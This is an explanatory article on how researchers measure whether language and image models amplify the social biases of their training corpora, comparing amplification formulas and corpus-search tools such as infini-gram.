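# Measuring whether language models amplify the biases of their training text

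## What it means for a model to exceed its training text

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of human writing, called its training corpus. The text it produces often links social groups to particular jobs, traits or acts, for example by making the nurse in a story a woman, the engineer a man, or the terrorist a Muslim. The model may have copied such a link from its corpus at about the same strength, or it may have made the link stronger. Researchers call the second case bias amplification.

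Whether a model has copied the bias in its training text or exceeded it affects where a remedy has to start. If the model has copied the bias, the developer has to change the text. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a set of open models for research on training, gave an early demonstration by repeating part of the training of several models on text with altered gender statistics. In the largest one, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a bias towards stereotypes became a bias against them. If the model has exceeded the bias in its text, better text may not be enough, because the same proportions in the text can lead to different results depending on how the training goes. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) showed this for image classification by training one type of network on samples of a single image collection, from a tenth of it to the whole,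 with the mix of classes and the number of training updates held constant. Amplification still changed with the size of the sample. Past a certain size, more data reduced it. It was also lower when the sample was very small, because a network that has barely learned a pattern cannot amplify it.

### How a model picks up associations

In training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could follow. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the word that really did follow would get a higher probability next time. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. Suppose the words "the nurse said that" occur 100 times in the corpus, and that "she" follows 80 times and "he" 20 times. If the model gives "she" the probability q and "he" the remainder, its average penalty is

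−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.8. So the training objective rewards a match with the corpus and offers nothing for going further. Where amplification does occur, it has to come from something else. One candidate is that most contexts in a corpus occur only once, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and it does this imperfectly.

Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into text by picking words. Its main setting is temperature, and lower temperatures favour the most likely words more strongly. If a model had correctly learned an 80% probability for "she", a rule that always picked the most likely word would still write "she" 100% of the time.

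An association here is how often or how strongly a social group is linked with a concept, such as an occupation or violence, in a text or in a model's output. The simplest measure is a share, such as the percentage of women among the nurses whose gender the text reveals. This differs from how often a group appears overall. If women are 30% of the people in a corpus and also 30% of its engineers, the corpus under-represents women compared with an even split, but it does not associate men with engineering more than with everything else.

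A model that has had only this kind of training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives but follows instructions poorly, so developers use post-training to turn it into an assistant. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) follows these steps in OLMo 3, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The first step was supervised fine-tuning on about 2.1 million instruction-response pairs. The next was preference optimisation on pairs of answers, one of which is treated as better, and the last was reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

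For a base model, the text to compare with is the pretraining corpus, the large collection used in the first stage of training. The choice is less clear for an assistant because it has also learned from fine-tuning data and from rewards for correct answers, and a reward is not text that a model could copy. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports a "total bias proportion" of 17.8% for a pretrained model, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after preference optimisation and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. By these figures, much of the growth occurs in post-training, but they do not establish whether the fine-tuning data already contained the bias.

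### Bias relative to what

Amplification is only one thing people mean when they call a model biased. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) defines social bias as the divergence of observed associations from reference associations. By this definition, a translation system that reproduces its training data exactly has no bias relative to the data but may have plenty relative to society. Anyone measuring bias therefore has to state the reference distribution, meaning the shares that would count as "no bias".

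Four references are common:

- An even split treats every group alike, so that half of all engineers should be women. Many measures assume it without saying so.
- A labour-force baseline takes the shares from official employment statistics, such as those of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.
- A press baseline takes them from a quantitative study of news coverage, for instance from a count of how often newspapers mention a religion together with violence.
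- The training corpus supplies the shares in the text from which the model learned. It is the only one of the four that can reveal amplification.

The same output can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compares pictures from three image generators with the people who run American hospitals. Of 100 chief executives drawn by Imagen, Google's generator, 68 were men, 18 more than in an even split. But that share was not statistically significantly different from the 73.2% among 4,397 real chief executives. Of Imagen's chief nursing officers, 38% were men, which is closer to an even split than to the 9.4% in real hospitals. Neither comparison shows what was in the pictures Imagen was trained on.

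The same problem arises with language models. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, had models write film scenes, podcasts and other media about people in 22 jobs and household tasks. Across five general-purpose models, about 66% of the protagonists were men. The male share was higher than in a survey of 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 19 of the 22 roles, but the average was below the roughly 75% that content analyses report for film and television. The models therefore overrepresent men if their output is judged as a picture of who does the work, but not if it is judged as an imitation of film and television. Kazemi and colleagues treat the choice of a target for models as a value judgement for deployers, policymakers and the communities affected. That seems right, but whether a model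 exceeds its corpus is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on what the shares ought to be.

### Splitting the gap

Workforce figures are easy to get, and training corpora are huge and often secret, so many studies compare the model with the world. The gap they find mixes two things. For any share,

model − world = (model − corpus) + (corpus − world)

The difference between the model's share and the real-world share always equals the difference between model and corpus plus the difference between corpus and world, because the corpus share cancels out. Only the difference between model and corpus can be amplification, and only if it is in the direction the corpus already leans. The difference between corpus and world existed before the model was trained.

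Comparing a model's output with real-world statistics can hide a lot. Suppose women make up 40% of the workers in an occupation, but a smaller share of the workers in that occupation mentioned in the corpus.

| Women's share, invented | World | Corpus | Model | Model − world | Model − corpus | Corpus − world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies | 40% | 25% | 25% | −15 | 0 | −15 |
| The model amplifies | 40% | 35% | 25% | −15 | −10 | −5 |
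| The model reverses the lean | 40% | 25% | 40% | 0 | +15 | −15 |

Comparing the models only with workforce figures would show the same 15-point gap in the top two rows, even though correcting the copying model requires different text and correcting the amplifying one also requires examining its training. The bottom row would show no gap, although the model had moved 15 points away from its corpus. These comparisons assume that all three shares cover the same occupation and use the same way of deciding who is a woman.

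A corpus usually differs from the world it describes because people write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows, a tendency that linguists call reporting bias. As *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains, text therefore underrepresents likely events and overrepresents unlikely ones. This bias is not specific to social groups. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) studied it using the typical colours of objects, which writers rarely mention. Earlier work had repeatedly found that smaller models amplify reporting bias, but the results for colour suggested that very large models can overcome some of it.

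For occupations, the gap between the text and the workforce can be large. Menis–Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Gender bias in machine learning*, searched some 131,000 English texts from two training collections, one of web pages and one for machine translation, and compared the results with British employment statistics. Men were 48% of technicians and associate professionals in the workforce but 82% of those whose gender the texts revealed. For clerical workers the figures were 30% and 61%. A model that reproduced the proportions in these texts exactly would differ from the workforce by more than 30 percentage points without amplifying the bias of its training text. The gap can also run the other way. In French texts men were about half of craft workers, compared with 90% in the French workforce. These numbers are rough because the search could determine a gender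 for only 5.5% of the English mentions, the clerical figure rests on 107 of them, and English web pages do not come only from Britain. But such errors would have to be very large to close a gap of 30 points.

Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues also sort biased translations by where the bias first appears. "The plumber" comes out masculine, and 98% of British plumbers are men, so the text and the workforce both skew male. "The doctor" also comes out masculine, but women were 58.8% of doctors across 28 European countries in 2021, so the male skew is in the text but not in the workforce. An error with no basis in the text counts as algorithmic. The scheme is useful for single sentences, but it can hide amplification. If 70% of the doctors in a corpus were men and a translation system wrote "he" every time, the scheme would attribute the result to the text and would not count the extra 30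 points.

It is also risky to infer the gender balance of the corpus from the gap between a model's output and workforce figures. Gadhia and colleagues found that, in all but the most male-dominated occupations, OLMo 3 made its characters female at a higher rate than in US employment figures. Yet most mentions of the chosen occupations in the fine-tuning data leaned male.

### Loose uses of the word

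The comparison with training data goes back at least to 2017, when *Men Also Like Shopping* measured how strongly activities were associated with gender in a set of labelled images, and then measured the same thing in the labels a model gave to new images of the same kind. Later papers have used "amplification" for many other comparisons.

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) found harmful associations in about 650,000 stories written by 23 models. A quarter of these associations appeared in at least half of the models, and they write that such associations "amplify bias" against locally salient groups. But they looked for traits that were over-represented within each model's own stories and did not compare the stories with a corpus, so their view that the associations probably come from shared pretraining data remains a guess.

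Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked people and two models how different groups would interpret inkblots and abstract art. The models' answers were far more sharply divided by group than people's were, which they describe as "stereotype amplification". In their abstract, they prefer "stereotype hallucination", which fits better because the models' stereotypes were not based on any real difference between the groups.

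*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) defines an image generator's "amplification gap" as the distance between its output and the US workforce. The average gap for the four generators is between 20 and 31 percentage points. The measure does not take the training corpus into account.

Even a study that compares a model with its corpus can use "amplification" in a way that does not fit. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, examined a model trained on hospital notes. In 21 of 32 significant results, the model's difference between patient groups ran in the opposite direction from the difference in the notes, and Soetan classes these results as amplification. For example, "refused" was about twice as frequent in notes on Black patients as in notes on white patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than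 for white men. This reverses the pattern in the corpus, as in the bottom row of the table above. The reversal may be partly due to mismatched units, because Soetan took each patient's race from the hospital's database, whereas the model had only the notes, and a note that never mentions race contains no association between race and wording for a model to copy.

The loose usage matters most in arguments about remedies. People often respond to findings of bias by saying that models merely mirror their data, so cleaner data would solve the problem. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, answer that models also amplify bias, with effects that exceed both the training data and the humans who wrote it. The data and the humans are separate baselines, and a study that compares models with one is not evidence about the other. They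 report that nearly all the research they review came from outsiders without access to the training data, so most of it is unlikely to have compared models with the corpus. Their argument is stronger when they point to biases that no corpus could have supplied, such as preferences that models develop between entirely new groups of equally good candidates. Such biases are a fair reason to doubt that clean data would be enough, but they are not amplification, because they were not in the data to begin with.

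A direct test needs a model whose training corpus can be searched. *How far can bias go?* (2024) used OLMo, a model trained on Dolma, a public corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The study counted how often gendered words appeared in the same sentence as each of 220 occupations in Dolma, then prompted OLMo to see which genders it gave to people in those jobs.

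## Formulas for amplification and what each one counts

*How far can bias go?* reports women's share in the corpus and in the model's output for each occupation. To judge the model as a whole, researchers have to combine hundreds of these numbers into one. Several formulas do this, and they can give conflicting results for the same model. Some depend on how often women appear overall, and others mainly on how strongly gender is associated with occupation.

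### The mean increase

*Men Also Like Shopping* starts from a bias score. For a concept o, such as cooking, and a group g, such as women, the score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where c(o, g) is the number of times the concept and the group occur together, and the sum runs over all the groups. The score is therefore the group's share of the concept. In imSitu, a collection of labelled pictures of activities, women's share of cooking was 0.66.

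A concept leans towards a group if the group's share in the training data is above 1/|G|, where |G| is the number of groups. With two groups the threshold is one half. The trained model then labels new pictures, and the same score is worked out from its labels. The mean amplification is

(1/|O|) × Σ [b_model(o, g) − b_train(o, g)]

where |O| is the number of concepts and the sum covers only the pairs with b_train(o, g) above 1/|G|. Women made up 0.84 of the people whom the model labelled as cooking, so cooking contributes 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18. The average was 0.050 over 212 activities, and 0.036 over 66 kinds of object in MS-COCO, another picture collection.

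This calculation needs no correct labels for the new pictures and assumes only that they are of the same kind as the training pictures. Not needing labels makes it easy to apply to language models, because nobody can say what gender "the nurse" in an invented story ought to have. But the assumption is harder to defend for language models, since a researcher's prompts may look nothing like the corpus.

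The labels in that study were the model's top guesses. Using only top guesses can exaggerate a bias, just as always choosing the most likely word does. In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) examined the probabilities the model assigned to the labels and found amplification there too.

### Directional amplification

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three faults in the mean increase. One is that it can count a group as associated with a task just because the group is common. Their worked example leaves the groups and task unnamed, but here they are men, women and ovens. A collection shows 90 men, 30 of them with an oven, and 30 women, 20 of them with an oven. Men are 30 of the 50 people with ovens, so the formula counts ovens as associated with men, even though only a third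 of the men have one, compared with two-thirds of the women. If a model then gives an oven to every woman and no man, it makes the association with women as strong as possible. But men's share of the people with ovens falls from 0.6 to 0, so the formula returns −0.6, which would indicate a large reduction in bias.

Something similar happened in MS-COCO, which has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men were 56% of the people pictured with ovens, a smaller share than if gender and ovens were unrelated. The model linked ovens to women even more strongly than the dataset did, and the formula gave −0.10.

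The mean increase also leaves out any group below the threshold. With three groups, it can return zero when a model has pushed one group's share further down and another's further up. It can also give different scores to models that make the same number of errors. Suppose an object appears with 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men. A model that wrongly removes it from the ten men raises women's share from 0.8 to 1, an increase of 0.2. A model that wrongly adds it to the ten women without it raises their share only to 0.83. Both models make ten errors in the stereotyped direction, but the first model's score is six times as high.

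The remaining fault is that the formula mixes two kinds of error. A model may guess the activity from the person's gender, or the gender from the activity. Wang and Russakovsky's own formula keeps them apart:

(1/(|A||T|)) × Σ [y Δ + (1 − y)(−Δ)]

Here |A| is the number of groups, |T| is the number of tasks (their word for concepts), and the sum runs over every pair of a group a and a task t. The switch y is 1 if the two occur together more often in the training data than they would by chance, that is, if P(a, t) > P(a)P(t). Otherwise it is 0. Δ is the change in probability, and it comes in two versions:

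- Group to task: Δ = P(model predicts t, given a) − P(t, given a)
- Task to group: Δ = P(model predicts a, given t) − P(a, given t)

A change counts as amplification if it is an increase for a pair that already occurs more often than chance, or a decrease for a pair that occurs less often. In the oven example, the group-to-task version gives a fall of 0.33 for men, who are paired with ovens less often than chance, and a rise of 0.33 for women, who are paired with them more often. Both changes count as positive, so the result is 0.33 instead of −0.6. The two models with ten errors each now get the same score, 0.1.

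The two versions can point to different causes. In MS-COCO, men were 70% of the people pictured with keyboards, but 83% in the model's labels. The model found keyboards in only 0.20% of the pictures of men, when 0.32% contained one. But it labelled the person as a man in 78% of the pictures that contained a keyboard. The excess came from guessing gender, so a better object detector would not have reduced it.

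Wang and Russakovsky also covered the people in the pictures, which leaves a model less evidence of gender. The mean increase grew from 0.010 to 0.019. The directional formula shows why. Task-to-group amplification rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model now inferred gender from the objects, while group-to-task amplification fell slightly.

The remedies differ as well. A system that doesn't need to guess gender can stop guessing it, which removes task-to-group amplification completely. Group-to-task amplification affects what a system decides about people whose group is known or visible. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) measures it in the automated scoring of pupils' work. The study takes the gap in high scores between English-language learners and other pupils in the model's output, and subtracts the same gap in the labelled data.

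A researcher can test a language model in the task-to-group direction by supplying an occupation and seeing which gender the model predicts. For the group-to-task direction, the researcher supplies a gender and looks at the predicted occupation. Wang and Russakovsky did both with FitBERT, a program that fills in blanks using the language model BERT. Since a blank has no correct answer, they had to choose the reference associations themselves, and they tried four options on the same outputs.

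| Reference | Occupation to pronoun | Pronoun to occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Even split between "he" and "she" | 0.1368 | 0.0084 |
| Even split between "he", "she" and "they" | 0.0914 | 0.0056 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.0372 | −0.0002 |
| US labour force, 2016 | −0.1254 | −0.0089 |

The sign changes from the top of the table to the bottom, although the model is the same. Only the Wikipedia row measures amplification in the strict sense, because Wikipedia was part of BERT's training corpus. In that row, the effect is small when the model predicts the pronoun (0.0372 ± 0.0307) and almost zero when it predicts the occupation.

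### Distance from a stated reference

Bommasani and Liang turn their definition of bias into a method called DivDist, which has the reference built into its formula. It works in three steps:

s = [SoA(T, G₁), …, SoA(T, Gₖ)]

p = s / (sum of s)

bias = D(p, p₀)

T is now a single target concept, and G₁ to Gₖ are the social groups. SoA is the strength of association between the concept and a group. For text, the default SoA is the number of three-sentence passages that mention the concept and link it to the group. Dividing each count by the sum of the counts (normalisation) gives the shares p. D measures the distance between p and the reference shares p₀, by default as the sum of the absolute differences.

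Suppose 80 passages link nurses to women and 20 link them to men, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The bias is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 relative to an even split, and zero relative to a corpus with the same shares. The method works for any number of groups, and Bommasani and Liang use it for associations with white, Hispanic and Asian people as well as for gender. They can also apply it to a model's internal representations by changing SoA, which is how they compared GPT-2, an early language model, with its training data.

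A distance has no direction. If women are 80% of the nurses in a corpus, a model that makes them 90% and a model that makes them 70% are both 0.2 away from it, but only one of them amplifies. One solution is to measure how far the corpus and the model each are from an even split, and then subtract. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, do this for pictures, in percentage points:

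|G − 50| − |T − 50|

One formula for amplification is |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures for an occupation and T is the percentage in the training pictures. It measures how much further the generated pictures are from an even split than the training pictures are. If women are 25% of engineers in training and 10% in the output, those percentages are 25 and 40 points away from 50%, so the result is 40 − 25 = 15 points of amplification.

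With two groups, the change in distance from an even split equals the mean increase, provided that the lean stays on the same side. If women's share falls from 60% in the training data to 30% in the model's output, the mean increase formula gives a drop of 30 points for women, who were the majority. The distance from an even split grows by 10 points, which looks like amplification although the model has reversed the lean. Seshadri and colleagues avoid this by leaving out occupations that change sides, but their average then excludes reversals, which may be the largest changes a model has made.

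### The slope across words

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, do not start from a list of occupations. They give a score to every word in the text apart from gendered words and very common ones:

bias(w) = log [P(w | f) / P(w | m)]

P(w | f) measures how often the word w occurs near female words such as "she" and "woman", with an adjustment for how common female words are. P(w | m) does the same for male words. A word for which the female figure is twice the male one gets a score of log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. They compute the scores once in the corpus and once in text generated by a model trained on it, and then fit a straight line:

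bias_model(w) = β × bias_corpus(w) + c

The slope β measures how much the generated text stretches or shrinks the differences between words. If two words score 1 and −1 in the corpus and 1.2 and −1.2 in the generated text, the slope is 1.2, and the model has amplified the difference between them. The intercept c measures any shift all the words share, such as a general move towards men.

A slope below 1 is harder to interpret because the slope equals the correlation between the two sets of scores multiplied by the ratio of their spreads. If the scores in the generated text are spread as widely as those in the corpus but correlate with them at 0.4, the slope is 0.4. The model's associations are then as strong as those in the corpus, but often attached to different words. Errors in the corpus counts also pull the slope towards zero. So the slopes of 0.15 to 0.40 that Bordia and Bowman found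 before they tried to reduce the bias do not prove that their models weakened the associations they had learned. They also report the average size of the scores with the signs removed. A low correlation does not affect this average, but the average does not show whether the same words are biased in the same direction.

### The signed mean

The formula in *How far can bias go?* is the simplest:

(1/|O|) × Σ (GP − TS)

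GP is women's share for an occupation in the generated text, and TS is their share in the training text. The symbols are close to those of Seshadri and colleagues, but this formula averages the change in women's share across occupations, without measuring distance from 50%. If the share rises by 6 points in one occupation and falls by 2 in another, the signed mean is 2 points.

The study uses "amplification" in two senses, which causes confusion. It labels positive values "amplification" and negative values "de-amplification", so a model that raises women's share of every occupation counts as amplifying bias, even where men were in the majority. Elsewhere, it describes the base OLMo model as amplifying gender bias because women's share fell. Each usage is coherent, since the first refers to women's presence and the second to their absence, but neither shows that gender and occupation have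 become more closely linked.

### Nurses and engineers

The formulas can give very different results for the same data, as this invented example shows. In a corpus with equal numbers of nurses and engineers, women are 80% of the nurses and 20% of the engineers. In the model's output, women are 70% of the nurses and 10% of the engineers.

| Formula | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean increase | Does the group in the lead gain share? | 0 |
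| Directional, task to group | Given the occupation, does the choice of gender strengthen the corpus's associations? | 0 |
| DivDist from an even split | How far are the shares from equal? | 0.60 in the corpus, 0.60 in the model |
| DivDist from the corpus | How far has the model moved, in either direction? | 0.20 |
| Slope | Are the differences between words or occupations larger than in the corpus? | 1.10 |
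| Signed mean | Has women's average share gone up or down? | −0.10 |

The share of women falls by 10 points in both occupations, so the signed mean is −0.10. This drop weakens the stereotype for nurses and strengthens it by the same amount for engineers, so the mean shift in the stereotyped direction is zero and the average distance from an even split does not change. The table omits the group-to-task version of the directional formula because it requires prompts that state the gender and leave the occupation open.

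The slope is above 1 because it uses logarithms. In the corpus, the odds that a nurse is a woman are 80 to 20, or 4, and the odds for an engineer are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio of 16. In the model's output the odds are 2.33 and 0.11, and the odds ratio is 21. With only two occupations, the slope is the logarithm of 21 divided by the logarithm of 16, which is 1.10. (This uses the odds within each occupation in place of Bordia and Bowman's word counts. Their adjustment for how common male and female words are adds the same amount to every score, so it changes the intercept but not the slope.)

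So the gap between nurses and engineers is 60 percentage points in both texts, but it has grown when measured as an odds ratio. The odds ratio reflects the fact that a fall from 20% to 10% halves the share of engineers who are women, while a fall from 80% to 70% reduces the share of nurses who are women by only an eighth. Both scales are valid, but anyone who chooses between them after seeing the results can also choose whether to report amplification.

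If one model's bias rises from 0 to 0.05 and another's from 0.90 to 0.95, the difference is 0.05 in both cases. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, consider the first case more worrying because the model has introduced a bias where there was none. They therefore divide the difference by the sum of the two values, which gives 1 for the first model and about 0.03 for the second. This is a defensible way to rank problems, but it gives the highest possible score to a case in which there was no bias to amplify.

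### Under-representation is a separate quantity

Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, list under-representation as a separate harm from stereotyping, which concerns what a group is associated with. *Less can be more* (2024), a study of data for recognising facial expressions, measures the two separately. It measures stereotyping with Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when group and category are unrelated, to 1, when one determines the other.

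In the example of the nurses and engineers, women's overall share falls from 50% to 40%, while Cramér's V rises from 0.60 to 0.61. The model under-represents women compared with its corpus but hardly changes the link between gender and occupation.

A study that reports only the signed mean can also miss amplification. Suppose women's share rises from 80% to 90% among nurses and falls from 20% to 10% among engineers. Women are still half of all the people, and the signed mean is zero, but the mean increase is 0.10, the slope is 1.58, and Cramér's V has risen to 0.80.

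This confusion has affected a well-known result. Wang and Russakovsky reanalysed the predictions behind the MS-COCO figure and found a mean increase of 0.040, but the model had also labelled 75.6% of the people as men when only 71.2% were. When they adjusted the cut-off for choosing "man" so that the overall share matched the data, the mean increase dropped to 0.001, compared with 0.021 under the constraints that *Men Also Like Shopping* had proposed as a remedy. Nearly all of the apparent amplification had come from the model labelling too many people as men overall.

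Language models can also shift in this way. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training raised women's share across occupations while the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted. A signed mean would show only the rise. Kazemi and colleagues report two figures. When models wrote media instead of answering direct questions, their choices moved towards men by 0.72 on a scale from −2 to 2, and the correlation with people's survey answers fell by about 0.23. This study compares models with a survey rather than a corpus, but a study of amplification also needs one number for the overall shift and another for how closely group and concept are associated.

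### What averages leave out

Even a suitable formula loses information when it averages over concepts. *Men Also Like Shopping* reports a mean increase of 0.050, but only 45.75% of the activities showed amplification, and some changed a great deal. Men's share of "serving" fell from 0.402 to 0.122. The mean increase was 0.072 for activities in which one gender's share started above 70%.

Averages can also hide opposite changes. FitBERT favoured "he" overall, which strengthened the bias for some occupations and weakened it for others, compared with the US labour force. According to Wang and Russakovsky, these effects roughly cancelled out in the total. They recommend giving the result for each pair of group and task, with confidence intervals, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can be equally accurate but differ in measured bias. Of the 48 recent fairness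 papers they surveyed, 25 gave no confidence intervals.

The averages above also give every concept the same weight. An occupation that occurs in 30 passages counts as much as one that occurs in 30,000, although a few unusual passages can change the rarer occupation's share by many points. Weighting by frequency would make the average steadier, but a few common occupations would then dominate it.

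Some associations will also be missing from any list of single concepts. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) extends the directional formula to combinations of several attributes, but Tokas and colleagues point out that the extended version cannot tell an increase in bias from a decrease. They also describe a case in which the labels look balanced but the data are not. Half the people cooking in a set of pictures are women. Most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men do not, but nobody has labelled the hairnets. A model may learn to connect hairnets, cooking and women, and then label too many cooks as women. The mean increase and the directional formula would both be zero, because gender and cooking are balanced in the labels.

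One way to avoid this problem is to train a second program to guess a person's gender from the labels, first from the true ones and then from the model's. If it guesses better from the model's labels, they contain more information about gender than the true ones. However, the result depends on the second program. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) notes that one such measure for image captions can give inconsistent scores when researchers change the tool that turns sentences into numbers.

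### What two genders leave out

Most of the 304 papers that Stańczak and Augenstein surveyed treat gender as either male or female. This simplifies the arithmetic, because the share of women also determines the share of men, but it excludes people who are neither from the results. The singular "they" is also difficult to interpret, because writers use it both for non-binary people and for anyone whose gender they do not know.

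Counting gender-neutral words as a third category can change a result even if the question is only about women and men. *How far can bias go?* discards any output that contains no gendered words or contains words for both genders. Suppose a corpus refers to nurses as "she" 80 times and "he" 20 times, and a model writes "she" 40 times, "he" 10 times and "they" 50 times. Women's share of the gendered mentions is 80% in both, so a two-gender formula shows no change. If "they" counts as a third category, women's share falls from 80% to 40%, and the DivDist distance from the corpus is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.0, half its maximum.

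## Counting associations in a training corpus

Every formula in the previous section assumes that the shares in the training corpus are known. Calculating them requires counting associations in a text far too long to read. The researcher has to obtain the corpus, find the places that mention a concept such as an occupation, decide whether each place links the concept to a social group, and convert the totals into shares.

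A program that counts gendered words near an occupation can easily link them to the wrong person. In the invented text "The nurse handed the surgeon his gloves. She had worked a double shift," most readers would take the nurse for a woman and the surgeon for a man. A program that searches only the sentence containing "nurse" finds "his" and counts the nurse as male. A program that searches both sentences finds "his" and "she", and has to count both or discard the text.

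### Searching trillions of words

Scanning a whole corpus for every question would take too long, so researchers build an index first. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of tools with the same name and applies them to ten corpora. One tool uses the search engine Elasticsearch to find and count documents that contain a word, a phrase or a combination such as "nurse" and "she". Another scans an entire corpus and counts features such as document lengths, web addresses and exact duplicates.

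*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) counts exact phrases using an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "the nurse said" are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program calculates the count from where the first and last appear. This takes about 20 milliseconds on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The first indexes covered Dolma and three other public corpora: C4, a collection of filtered web pages; the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources; and RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's LLaMA models.

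Such an index takes up several times as much disk space as the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text and indexed 46 terabytes, including three 2025 releases of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which many training corpora are made. Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026), in *Infini-News*, then used Infini-gram mini to index 1.357 billion news articles that Common Crawl had collected since August 2016.

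| Tool | What a count refers to | How to find two words together |
|---|---|---|
| What's In My Big Data | Documents | Search for both in one document |
| infini-gram | Occurrences of a sequence of tokens | Search for both within 100 tokens, or up to 1,000 |
| infini-gram mini | Occurrences of a string of characters | Retrieve the documents and check them |
| Infini-News | Occurrences in news articles | Retrieve the articles and check them |

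The unit of counting matters because long documents repeat words. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* warns that a term used twice in one article counts twice in Infini-News. It also notes that the years refer to when Common Crawl collected an article, which is close to, but not always the same as, the publication date.

infini-gram has problems of its own. It searches for tokens, and "nurse", "Nurse" and "nurse" with a space in front can be different tokens. *Counting Clues*, a study of medical diagnosis, therefore searched for several spellings of each term. *Counting Clues* (2025) also had to split its longer searches, because infini-gram accepts at most four alternatives joined by "or", and then correct for texts that matched more than one part.

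A search for two words together can return zero even when the pair is in the corpus. According to *API Endpoint*, infini-gram's online documentation, when a word has more than 50,000 matches, the tool examines a random sample of 50,000 documents that contain it and estimates the total from those. Even a simple pair such as "birds" and "oil" may come back as zero, according to the same page. Pronouns are among the most common words in English, so sampling affects nearly every search for gender. Suppose "she" occurs in 500 million documents, and 3,000 of those mention a beekeeper nearby. A sample of 50,000 would contain 0.3 of them on average, so the most likely estimate is zero. Users can raise the limit to 500,000, but the sample would still contain only about three.

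It is safer to retrieve the documents that mention the occupation and look for gendered words in them. *How far can bias go?* did this with What's In My Big Data, taking a sample of 100,000 documents for each occupation. If a sample is random, the 95% margin of error for a share p is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of mentions that reveal a gender. That number can be much smaller than the number of documents. In the English texts that Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues searched, only 5.5% of mentions revealed one. At that rate, 100,000 documents with one mention each would give 5,500 usable mentions, and the margin for a share of 30% would be 1.2 percentage points. This is small for most purposes, but an amplification of one or two points in a single occupation would be hard to detect.

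The formula doesn't account for errors from non-random sampling. Search engines normally rank results by relevance, which tends to favour short documents that repeat the search term, such as job advertisements, so the first 100,000 results may differ from the rest. A sample with duplicates is also less informative than one of the same size without them, because a second copy of a document adds nothing about how other writers use a word.

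### Choosing the words

The researcher needs one list of words for the concept and another for each group. Many occupation words have other uses. "Pilot" can mean a trial run, "nurse" and "judge" can be verbs, and "Carpenter" and "Baker" are also surnames. Words for race produce even more false matches, because "black" and "white" usually refer to colours. Searching for a phrase such as "the pilot" removes some false matches but also loses real ones. Checking a few hundred matches by hand would show how serious the problem is for each word.

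A corpus can also cover a different group of workers in an occupation than employment statistics do. Bommasani and Liang found that English Wikipedia associates librarians more with men, although most American librarians are women. They explain that Wikipedia mostly discusses holders of senior posts, such as the Librarian of Congress, who have historically been men. The association is a real property of the text, and a model trained on Wikipedia could learn it.

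For gender, pronouns are the obvious choice because they are so common, but a program that only looks for words doesn't know whom a pronoun refers to. First names reveal gender more often than nouns such as "woman" do, and they are often the only clue to race. But some names belong to men and women alike, and a list of names that suits one country or generation may not suit another. The choice of words affects the results even when the lists are sensible. When Bommasani and Liang cut each group's list to three words, the rank correlation with the results from the full lists was 0.85. With five words it was 0.88. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the items in the same order.)

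Generic "he" is harder to classify. In "a doctor must keep his records for seven years", "his" refers to doctors of either sex, so counting it as a reference to a man overstates how many doctors in the corpus are men. But a model trained on the sentence learns to write "his" after "doctor", and a program that counts pronouns in the model's output will also count that "his" as a reference to a man. Generic "he" therefore belongs in both counts when testing whether the model uses male pronouns more than its corpus does, but in neither when comparing how many male doctors each text describes.

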